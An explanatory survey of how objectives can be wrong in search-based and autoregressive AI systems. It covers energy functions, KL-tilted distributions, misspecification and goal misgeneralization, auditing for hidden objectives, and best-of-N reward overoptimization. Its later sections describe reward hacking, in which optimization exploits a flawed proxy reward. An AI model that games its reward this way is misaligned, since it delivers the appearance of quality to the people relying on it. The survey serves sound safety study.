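# Misspecified objectives in inference-time optimization and autoregressive generation

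## Two ways to produce an output and the ways an objective can be wrong

An AI system can produce an output by searching for it or by sampling it. A system that searches looks, each time it is used, for the candidate that scores best on an explicit measure of quality. This is called inference-time optimization, where "inference" means running a finished system as opposed to training it. A system that samples draws its output from a probability distribution it learned beforehand. Language models do this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Route planners and constraint solvers mostly search, chatbots mostly sample, and many systems do both.

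A search system and a language model may both produce outputs that differ from what someone wanted. The search system evaluates its objective as a formula on every run, while the language model carries its objective in parameters fixed by training. An error in the objective therefore enters the two designs at different points, and finding it requires looking in different places.

### One task done both ways

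A delivery van leaves a depot with a list of stops to put in order. The textbook method treats this as a traveling salesman problem. A solver uses the travel time between every pair of stops to look for the order with the smallest total. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) observes that drivers often ignore the solver's order. Experienced drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is likely to be bad, where they can park and which stops are convenient to visit together. In the paper's four-stop illustration, the planned order is 4, 1, 2, 3, and the driver goes 4, 2, 1, 3.

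Mo and colleagues trained a neural network on routes that Amazon drivers in the United States had driven. The network generates a route one stop at a time, and each choice depends on the stops already chosen.

In the planner, the objective is a line of code that adds up minutes. A manager who dislikes the routes can read that line and change it. The network has no such line, because its standard for a good route is spread across parameters fitted to past routes. That standard is mixed with whatever else shaped those routes, including drivers' bad habits. The system that Mo and colleagues built also searches a little after training, by trying different first stops and keeping the route with the lowest operational cost.

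### Energy

An energy assigns one number to a whole candidate output, and lower is better. For example, total travel time is an energy over routes. A cost is another name for an energy, and a reward is an energy with the sign reversed. Energies can be added together, which makes it convenient to state several requirements at once. In a robot example from Dai and Du (2026), *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, one energy describes plausible movements, and the designer adds a term for the destination and another for the obstacles. A strict rule can also be added as a term that is zero when the output obeys the rule and very large when it does not.

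An energy can also define a probability distribution. Write y for a candidate output and E(y) for its energy. Then

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E(y′)) over every possible output y′.

The exponential turns low energy into high probability, so lowering a candidate's energy by one unit makes it about 2.7 times as probable. The partition function, Z, makes the probabilities add up to one. It is hard to compute because it is a sum over everything the system could output. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and the number of possible texts is far larger. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) counts V^T sequences of length T for a vocabulary of V tokens, so a 100-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives roughly 10^470 terms.

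Many uses of an energy don't require Z. Z is the same for every candidate, so a solver looking for the lowest energy can ignore it, and it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities. Computing the probability of a single output does require Z. Sampling is possible without Z but slow, because the usual methods take many small random steps between candidates, using differences in energy to decide which steps to keep.

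### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model gets around the enormous sum by splitting a sequence into steps. The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

At each step the network computes a hidden representation of the text so far, and a matrix converts this into one score per token in the vocabulary, the decomposition that *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. The program draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Softmax contains a partition function too, but this one sums over V tokens and not over V^T sequences. By Miranda's count the whole text costs V × T terms, or five million in the example above. (The negative logarithms of the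 step probabilities add up to an energy for the whole sequence, so the two kinds of model are closer relatives than they look.)

Pretraining supplies the probabilities. Developers take a large body of existing text and adjust the network's parameters to minimize the sum of −log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all of it, which makes each actual next token as probable as possible. This loss rewards resemblance to the data, including the parts that nobody had a reason to want. It does not measure truth or usefulness. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a model that writes taxi routes through Manhattan turn by turn after training on random walks. Its routes wander, overshoot the destination and loop back because the training routes did, which is good performance by the standard of its loss.

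Reinforcement learning then brings in a reward. The model generates outputs, a reward function r scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The standard version also charges a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

maximize, over π: the average of r(y) under π − λ × KL(π ‖ π0).

Here π0 is the base model, the learned distribution before the reward is applied, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Some rewards come from human preferences and others from a check of correctness, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that training on either kind of reward uses this same objective, and only the source of r differs. The algorithms in use only approximate this objective.

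### The tilted distribution

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution, the base model reweighted by the reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had this exponential form by the mid-2000s, and research on language models largely rediscovered it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters toward this distribution. A designer can also leave the base model unchanged and apply the reward at inference time, for instance by drawing several outputs and choosing among them by score. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) study such methods in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. These methods have to approximate the tilted distribution because its Z is again a sum over every possible output.

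The temperature λ sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the base model. Suppose a base model trained on drivers' habits can produce any of three routes, and the reward is minus the travel time in minutes.

| Route | Minutes | Base model | λ = 100 | λ = 10 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0.455 | under 0.001 |
| B | 46 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.339 | 0.007 |
| C | 40 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.206 | 0.992 |

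As λ grows without limit, the reward stops mattering and the output distribution approaches the base model's. As λ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward output among those with nonzero probability under the base model. A 35-minute route with base probability zero stays at zero whatever λ is. Language models offer less of this protection because softmax never outputs an exact zero. A bizarre text starts out very improbable, but if the reward function scores it highly enough, a small enough λ will make it the most probable output.

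### Direct and amortized optimization

The planner in the delivery example solves each day's problem from scratch. If x stands for the problem (today's stops) and f for the energy, it computes

y*(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x).

This is direct optimization, and inference-time optimization is the same thing seen from the side of the running system. The alternative is to train a model ŷ_θ, with parameters θ, that maps problems to answers:

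choose θ to minimize the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x) over many problems x.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes this loss and a variant that measures the distance between the model's answers and precomputed solutions. "Amortized" is used as in accounting, because the work of optimizing is done during training and spread over many later uses. In one of the tutorial's examples, which uses a model of handwritten digits, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

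Amos calls a model fully amortized if it has no access to f when it runs, and semi-amortized if it still evaluates f as it runs. The difference matters when looking for a wrong objective, because a fully amortized model does not contain f in readable form, even if it was trained on an explicit f.

Reinforcement learning fits this description well, and Amos treats the policies learned this way as a standard case. Pretraining fits only loosely, because imitating drivers amortizes an optimization only if the drivers were optimizing something, and the people who wrote the text used in pretraining were not all minimizing the same energy. Even so, arguments over which design is safer now usually start from the division between direct and amortized optimization.

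### Four places where an error can enter

**Misspecification** occurs when the written objective differs from the intended one. The planner minimizes minutes, although the company also cares about parking fines and closing times. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines misspecification as the gap between what the designer intended and implemented, and counts the training environment and algorithm as part of the implementation, along with the reward. By the same reasoning, the choice of training data is also part of the implementation, so training a taxi model on random walks specifies wandering as the objective.

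A written objective can also have the wrong form, and adjusting its numbers will not fix that. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to infer from Amazon routes what drivers were minimizing. Drivers tend to finish one zone before moving to the next, and a cost built only from travel between pairs of zones could not reliably reproduce that pattern, even after fitting. The resulting routes came closer to the drivers' once the objective included terms that rewarded staying within a cluster of zones.

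**A learning error occurs when a learned component differs from what it was meant to learn.** The component may be a reward model fitted to human judgments, a learned energy function, or the whole model that generates the outputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a grid world that earned a point for each apple, lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. The reward was correct throughout, but the training episodes were too short to show whether the agent should collect shields always or only when monsters were present.

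An **inference error** occurs when the procedure fails to find the optimum or to sample from its target distribution. A solver may run out of time, or a sampler may spend its whole run among similar candidates and never reach better ones. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) uses two long-established terms from machine translation research. A search error occurs when the procedure fails to find the output that the model scores highest, and a model error occurs when that highest-scoring output is a bad translation.

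A **world-model error** is a difference between the world and the world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) separates the world model from the specification, which states what effects are acceptable. If the planner's travel times ignore a closed bridge, the van will be late even though the objective can be right and the minimization exact. Errors in the objective and errors in the world model also come from different kinds of ignorance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that designers could in principle write down their own preferences given enough time, so their uncertainty about the reward is only uncertainty about how to express it. Designers may also lack facts about the world, which they can't get just by spending more time writing the objective.

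Sorting a given failure into one of these four can be difficult. The taxi model sometimes turns where no street exists, which could happen because its world model is bad or because it has lost track of the taxi's position, and the two faults need different repairs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), which introduced the model, reconstructed a street map from its outputs and found little resemblance to Manhattan. However, Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the version trained on random walks. Simple read-outs of the internal activations recognized 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They traced the illegal turns mainly to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position, which weakens on long rides far from the destination and lets the representation of a wrong intersection take over.

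### Intended, written and effective objectives

Suppose a company's intended objective is to deliver its parcels quickly and, above all, to get one of them to a pharmacy before it closes. The written objective, which the engineers give the planner, is only to minimize total travel time. The planner gets its travel times from a learned predictor, which badly underestimates the time needed to drive along a street that passes a school.

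| Route | Pharmacy open on arrival | Actual minutes | Predicted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 64 | 64 |
| Q | no | 60 | 60 |
| R | no | 70 | 57 |

The company would choose P. Q scores best on the written objective when the actual times are used. The planner outputs R because its effective objective, meaning what its outputs are actually selected for, is low predicted time, which in practice favours the street past the school. Better travel data would make the planner output Q instead of R, but the pharmacy still wouldn't get its parcel.

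Shah and colleagues, following earlier work by Ortega and others, make nearly the same distinction between what they call ideal, design and revealed objectives. They add that a system has no single revealed objective, because the goal that best describes its behaviour depends on the setting. The same is true of effective objectives. In a district without a school, for example, the planner would appear to minimize travel time exactly as written.

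An audit is an attempt to find the gap between the intended and the effective objective. An audit of the planner would have to find that the cost function has no term for the pharmacy and that the predictor is wrong about one street. An auditor who knows that the pharmacy matters can find the missing term by reading the cost function. Finding the predictor's error requires comparing predicted and actual times on routes that use that street.

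The auditor of a language model has a training loss, a large amount of data, perhaps a reward function, and a network whose effective objective nobody wrote down. *AuditBench* (2026) describes auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) distinguishes between two questions for an auditor, whether a model has a misaligned objective and what that objective is. For the delivery company, knowing that something is wrong would be enough to justify taking the planner out of service, but the engineers would need to know about the pharmacy and the school to repair it.

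## How an energy function and a next-token model can encode the same objective

Every language model implicitly assigns each text an energy, the sum of the negative logarithms of its next-token probabilities. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) showed in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that, for texts up to some maximum length, every energy function has a matching set of next-token scores that produces the same probabilities, and vice versa. In principle, then, a next-token model can encode any objective that a designer could write as an energy function. Converting between the two can take a great deal of computation, though, and an error in the original takes a different form in the result.

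### Translating in both directions

Let R(y) be the reward of a whole text y, so that the energy is −R(y). If we leave out the base model and the temperature for now, the probability of y is proportional to exp(R(y)). Any such reward can be split into a sum of rewards r(s, yₜ), one for each token yₜ given the text s before it. For example, if a checker scores only the finished answer, the last token gets the whole reward and the other tokens get zero.

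A next-token model gives each candidate token a score q(s, yₜ), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Using the small rewards as scores would be a mistake, because a token with no reward of its own may be the only way to reach a text with a high one. The scores need a correction for what can follow:

q(s, yₜ) = r(s, yₜ) + V(s⊕yₜ).

Here s⊕yₜ is the text with the new token added, and V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the next scores, which is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q(s, y′)) over every possible next token y′. V without brackets is still the vocabulary size. Nothing follows the last token, so q equals r there, and the calculation works backwards from the end.

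V(s) acts as a soft maximum over all the ways to finish the text. When one continuation is far better than the others, V(s) is close to that continuation's reward. Ten continuations with a reward of 1 each give 1 + log 10, or about 3.3, so V(s) depends on the number of good continuations as well as their quality. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this formula the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule of probability, which lets an autoregressive model split a text into steps.

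Going the other way takes a subtraction:

r(s, yₜ) = q(s, yₜ) − V(s⊕yₜ).

Getting next-token scores from an energy takes far more computation than getting a text's reward from a next-token model. To get the reward, a program runs the model along the text and does one sum over the vocabulary at each token, so the computation grows linearly with length. Next-token scores require V after each possible first token, which is a sum over every text that could follow, so the computation grows exponentially with length.

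A designer can't simply write down an energy for long texts and compute the language model that matches it. Extracting the implied reward from a trained model takes little enough computation for an auditor to try, but the total reward for a text is only the model's log-probability of that text plus a constant.

### One wrong number

A small example has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and texts of exactly two tokens. The intended rewards are R(AA) = 2, R(AB) = 0, R(BA) = 1 and R(BB) = 1, all given at the second token. Then V(A) = log(e² + e⁰), or 2.13, and V(B) = log(e¹ + e¹), or 1.69. Applying softmax to these first-token scores gives A a probability of 0.61. The second token is A with probability 0.88 if the first was A, and 0.5 if the first was B.

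If an engineer types 3 instead of 0 for R(AB), V(A) rises to 3.31 and the probability that the text starts with A rises to 0.83. The probability of a second A after a first A falls from 0.88 to 0.27. One wrong entry in the energy therefore makes two of the three next-token distributions wrong.

The same error has a different effect when it is in the network. Suppose the energy function is correct, but training left the network with a score of 3 instead of 0 for B after A, and every other score is correct.

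| | AA | AB | BA | BB | First token A | Second A after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Reward R(AB) set to 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Score of B after A set to 3 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

When the error is in the energy, AB gains probability from all three other texts. When it is in the network, AB gains probability only from AA, because the score of the first token has not changed. If the rewards for BA and BB stay at 1, the faulty network corresponds to R(AA) = 0.81 and R(AB) = 1.81. One wrong score therefore makes two rewards wrong, and an auditor who examines the rewards instead of the network's scores may look for two faults when there is only one.

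A wrong reward for one text of T tokens can change the next-token distribution at all T positions along that text, but nowhere else. How far back the change is noticeable depends on how probable the text already was. Blondel and colleagues show that the derivative of V with respect to a reward equals the probability of reaching the token that carries that reward. In the example, B follows A with probability 0.12, so raising R(AB) from 0 to 0.1 raises V(A) by only about 0.012, while raising R(AB) from 0 to 3 raises V(A) by 1.19. A slightly inflated reward on a very improbable text therefore barely changes the next-token distributions at early positions. If the reward is large enough to make the text probable, those distributions also shift towards it.

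### Reinforcement learning as distillation

Since nobody can afford the exact translation from energy to next-token scores, developers approximate it by training. The reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty can be rearranged, by writing out the penalty and collecting terms, into

average of R(y) under π − λ × KL(π ‖ π0) = λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*),

where π* is the tilted distribution and Z its partition function. The term λ log Z does not depend on the model, so raising the left side means shrinking the divergence between the model and the tilted distribution. Training never has to compute Z.

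Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating beliefs on evidence. The base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, the tilted distribution is the posterior, and training fits a network to approximate that posterior. Blondel and colleagues describe this training as distilling an energy function into a next-token model, which means training the next-token model to reproduce the distribution that the energy function defines.

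In the two-token example, if the base model makes all four texts equally likely and λ is 1, the tilted distribution is the one in the table. Training on the mistyped reward pushes the network towards a probability of 0.83 for a first A and 0.27 for a second, and the number 3 appears nowhere in the result. If an engineer later finds the typing error and corrects the reward function, a system that searches with the reward at inference time would use the corrected version on its next run, but the trained network keeps its probabilities until someone trains it again.

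Korbak and colleagues separate two ways this process can fail. The target distribution may not capture what people want, which is misspecification, or the network may not get close to the target, which is a learning error. They also point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward text (or shares it among texts that tie), even if the reward is perfect and the search covers every text. This loss of variety comes from the form of the objective, so a better reward function would not prevent it.

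The choice of divergence also affects which reward errors the model learns. KL(π ‖ π*) is an average over the model's own outputs, so in practice a text that the model never produces during training contributes nothing to the gradient, however high its reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore miss part of its target. If the reward is wrong in that part, the network avoids learning the error only by luck, and search with the same reward might still find it.

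### How close the copy gets

Blondel and colleagues bound the distance between the distilled model and its target:

KL ≤ 2T × the largest error in any next-token score,

where T is the maximum length and the bound holds for the divergence taken in either direction. The proof has two steps. If every score at one position is within ε of its correct value, the KL divergence at that position is at most 2ε. The divergence for a whole text is then the sum of the divergences at its positions, averaged over the texts that lead there.

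The bound grows linearly with length rather than exponentially, so long texts do not make the copy useless. For 100 tokens and score errors of at most 0.01, the bound is 2. But it is loose. For the network with the wrong score in the table above, the largest error is 3 and the bound is 12, while the network's actual divergence from the intended distribution is 0.50. The bound also requires the largest error over every possible context, which nobody can measure for a real language model.

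The equivalence has been tested only at small scale. Blondel and colleagues trained pairs of tiny Transformers on two sets of possible texts, one of 4,096 and one of 65,536, both small enough to compute Z exactly. In each pair, one network took the whole text as input and output a single reward, and the other scored each token given the text before it. Both kinds of network reached the same minimum loss, with nearly the same loss curves. The scores of the next-token network approached those of the best energy network once the researchers had converted them with the formula for q.

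In one variant, the target put nearly all its probability on a single text. The two distributions converged but the scores did not, because the exact score of a text with almost no probability hardly affects the loss. A reward read out of a trained model is therefore least reliable for texts the model almost never writes, which may include the ones an auditor worries about.

The exact equivalence holds for functions that can store a separate number for every context. A real network has to compute its scores. While r scores only the token itself, q must also include a prediction of V, the value of all possible futures, based only on the past. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that a large enough Transformer can approximate the correct scores to any desired accuracy. However, the theorem requires a network whose width grows with the vocabulary, and it does not guarantee that training will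 find the right parameters. Blondel and colleagues leave open whether R or q is harder to learn.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training does not account for the future and so produces models that fail at planning. Blondel and colleagues answer that the loss does not cause this, because the scores that minimize it already contain V, which does account for the future. If they are right, planning failures are no less common, but they come from errors in learning, so changing the loss is not the obvious fix.

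### Multiplying two models token by token

Adding two energies amounts to multiplying the two probability distributions and renormalizing. Multiplying two language models' next-token probabilities, renormalizing and drawing a token at each step takes little computation, but it does not sample from the product of the two models' distributions over whole sequences. The scores for a sum of two rewards depend on the V of that sum, which is not in general the sum of the two V's.

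Suppose two models are combined by multiplying their probabilities, and each text starts with either a generic phrase or a name. Both models give the generic phrase a probability of 0.6 and the name 0.4. After the generic phrase, the first model gives ending X 0.9 and ending Y 0.1, and the second does the reverse. After the name, both always produce the same ending. Multiplying token by token gives the openings weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so 69% of texts start with the generic phrase. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts gives the generic opening a total weight of 0.36 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.065, against 0.16 for the name, so only 29% of texts should start with the generic phrase. The token-by-token method gives a different result because it renormalizes at the second step, which removes the factor of 0.18 that reflects how much the models differ after the generic phrase.

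Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early language model. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy", since its opening words are plausible under both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". The researchers then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a favourite physicist and author. The correlation with those scores was 0.958 for the whole-text product and 0.090 for the token-by-token product. This was a toy experiment with an old model, and all 200 completions came from the token-by-token method, but these limitations probably don't explain such a large gap.

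The same problem arises when the output must follow rules. A program that must produce valid code can block, at each step, every token that would break the grammar. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows that such stepwise methods are exact only if each token's weight includes the expected future potential, which is the average score of the finished text given the tokens so far. Its logarithm is again V, measured relative to the base model, and it is typically just as hard to compute.

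Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, extends several partial texts at once. It weights each one by the factors that local renormalization discards, and periodically drops low-weight texts and copies high-weight ones. On tasks such as writing database queries and designing molecules, small open models using this method outperformed models more than eight times their size. The methods whose outputs were closest to the true product also performed best. Chan and colleagues also found that a closer approximation usually came with higher accuracy when they multiplied models, but not when they averaged them.

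### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Even with a single model, a small change can have a different effect when applied at each token than when applied to whole texts. Low-temperature decoding, a common setting for language models, raises every next-token probability to a power α greater than one and renormalizes at each step. (The temperature here, 1/α, applies to single tokens and is separate from the λ that weighs a reward against the base model.) The power distribution raises the probability of each whole text to the power α and renormalizes once. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that low-temperature decoding samples from the power distribution.

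Suppose token A leads to one completion with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2 the results are:

| Text | Base model | Power distribution | Low-temperature decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only completion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| B and each of its three completions | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The power distribution squares the probability of each completion and then adds the results, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12. Low-temperature decoding adds the probabilities before squaring, so B gets 0.6², or 0.36. Low-temperature decoding therefore makes the single most probable text less likely than it was under the base model, even though it is meant to favour probable outputs.

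*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that low-temperature decoding and the power distribution generally differ. Low-temperature decoding divides each text's weight by the product of that text's per-step normalizers, while the power distribution divides every text's weight by the same Z. The two can agree only if that product is the same for every text. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), multiplying the low-temperature probabilities by a correction for future tokens turns them into those of the power distribution. In the example, the correction is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, and its logarithm is again V. The two methods coincide on the last token because there are no future tokens to correct for.

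The power distribution attracted attention because it seemed to improve reasoning. Karan and Du approximated it with a procedure that repeatedly rewrites the text from a random position onwards and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. Without any training, their sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on some programming tasks. The gains appeared to come from the explicitly specified target.

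Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the samplers reach their target, the power distribution, at all. At large α, the rewriting procedure mostly climbs to higher-probability texts and gets stuck there. A sequential Monte Carlo version that started with 64 partial texts had the equivalent of only about 8 within 64 tokens, and the texts that survived to the end of generation shared only 6 distinct beginnings. A cruder variant of best-of-N (draw several outputs and keep the best-scoring one), which keeps copying the most probable partial texts, recovered most of the gains. Although the written objective was the power distribution, the samplers' effective objective was closer to finding a text that is very probable under the base model.

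Talwar and colleagues also tested the target itself. The power distribution is a tilted distribution whose reward is λ(α − 1) log π0(y), so reinforcement learning can distil it into a model. The models they trained this way came much closer to the target than the samplers had, but improved on the accuracy of low-temperature decoding only for some models and tasks. A faithful approximation had helped Loula and colleagues, whose target included checks on the code. Talwar and colleagues' target used only the base model's probabilities, which are only sometimes a guide to the right answer. Reducing inference error helps when the written objective is good, but can otherwise make the output follow a wrong objective more closely.

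### What the equivalence settles

Any distribution over texts of limited length can be written as either an energy function or a next-token model. An argument that next-token models cannot represent a certain objective, or that only an energy function can score a text as a whole, therefore has to be about learning or search. The two forms differ in what people specify, what they approximate, and how much computation remains at inference. An energy function scores a finished text and leaves the search for later. A trained next-token model is easy to sample from, but its probabilities already approximate the result of a search too large to complete.

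Linguists made a similar choice in the 1990s. According to *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating language with simpler, direct descriptions of what those procedures seemed designed to achieve. These descriptions are easier to read and criticize, but someone still has to find the output that best satisfies them.

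## How stronger search enlarges errors in the objective

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-reward output among N draws from the base model, is the simplest way to search at inference time. A larger N makes the search stronger but requires more computation. If the reward is imperfect, a larger N also raises the chance that the selected output is one whose reward overstates its quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bid tends to exceed what the item is worth.

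### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Rank everything the base model could write by reward, and give each output a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N draws falls below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's density at u is N × u^(N−1). That density is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the output's probability. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, and since log u averages −1/N for a winner,

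KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 3.6 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms) for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many candidates.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no output appears twice among the candidates. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The same maximum applies when the reward is a pass/fail check that half of the base model's outputs pass, if the program breaks ties at random. For long texts with finely graded rewards, the formula is close to the true divergence if N² times the probability of the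 most likely text is far below one.

Best-of-N can select an output only if the model draws it, so it makes any given output at most N times as probable as in a single draw.

### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

Suppose an imperfect reward, or proxy, equals an output's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest proxy score among 100 sampled outputs averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. True value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of that score, and the selected output's true value averages only about 1.8. Sampling more outputs widens the average gap between score and true value, but it also raises the average true value.

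A second reward equals the true value for 99% of outputs. The other 1% share a flaw, such as an invented citation that the reward model scores as evidence. They score 6, but their true value is −2. The true values of ordinary outputs follow a standard normal distribution cut off at 5, so the search selects a flawed output whenever the model generates one.

| N | KL bound | Noisy reward: proxy score | Noisy reward: true value | Flawed reward: true value |
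|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

Under the flawed reward, the true value peaks at about N = 13 and then falls, which is overoptimization. Yet the flawed reward looks more accurate on the base model's own outputs, where its mean squared error is 0.64 (an error of 8, squared, on 1% of outputs), against 1 for the noisy reward. An engineer who compared the two on ordinary samples would pick the one that fails under search. Performance under search depends on which outputs have the errors, and the flawed reward's largest errors are on bad outputs.

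### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also make a search fail if extreme ones are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

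Suppose a search finds an output with a proxy score of 10, where the score is the true value plus an error and true values are standard normal. If errors are also standard normal, the most likely combination is a true value of 5 and an error of 5, which is e^25 times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If instead the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 has probability one in a thousand, while a true value above 5 has probability of about three in ten million. Nearly every output that scores above 10 is then an output with an ordinary true value and a huge error.

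Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the outputs that meet it falls back to the base model's average. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, that average instead grows without bound. Best-of-N acts much like a required score, because its winner usually comes from around the highest-scoring 1/N of the base model's outputs.

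A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. If the score distribution has the 1/x³ tail, raising the total probability of scores above 100,000 to one in 10,000 increases the average score by at least about 10, with a divergence from the base model of about 0.002. Raising the average of a standard normal score by 10 would take a divergence of 50. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but this does not mean that training would find them.

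They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most score distributions looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token strings found only strings that the language model would almost never write. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and add about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings but found no sign of the catastrophic case.

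Light tails are not enough, though, if the error depends on the true value. In another of their examples, true values are standard normal, outputs with true values between −1 and 1 carry a wide normal error, and all other outputs carry none. The error averages zero at every true value. Even so, the highest scores all come from the middling outputs, and the true value of the selected outputs levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outputs near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, so they come to dominate.)

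Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can also introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fall below the range.

### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which avoided the cost of human judges by replacing them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers called this model's score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward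 of the results. Since the gold reward is the true objective by construction, any fall in it comes from optimizing a faulty proxy.

The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve bends down more gently, since log d grows more slowly than d. The best-of-N formula also passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to N = 1,000 and then checked its prediction up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

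Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peaks in gold reward and less overoptimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise alone would never make the gold reward fall, so their proxies must have had errors of another kind, perhaps like the flaw in the example above.

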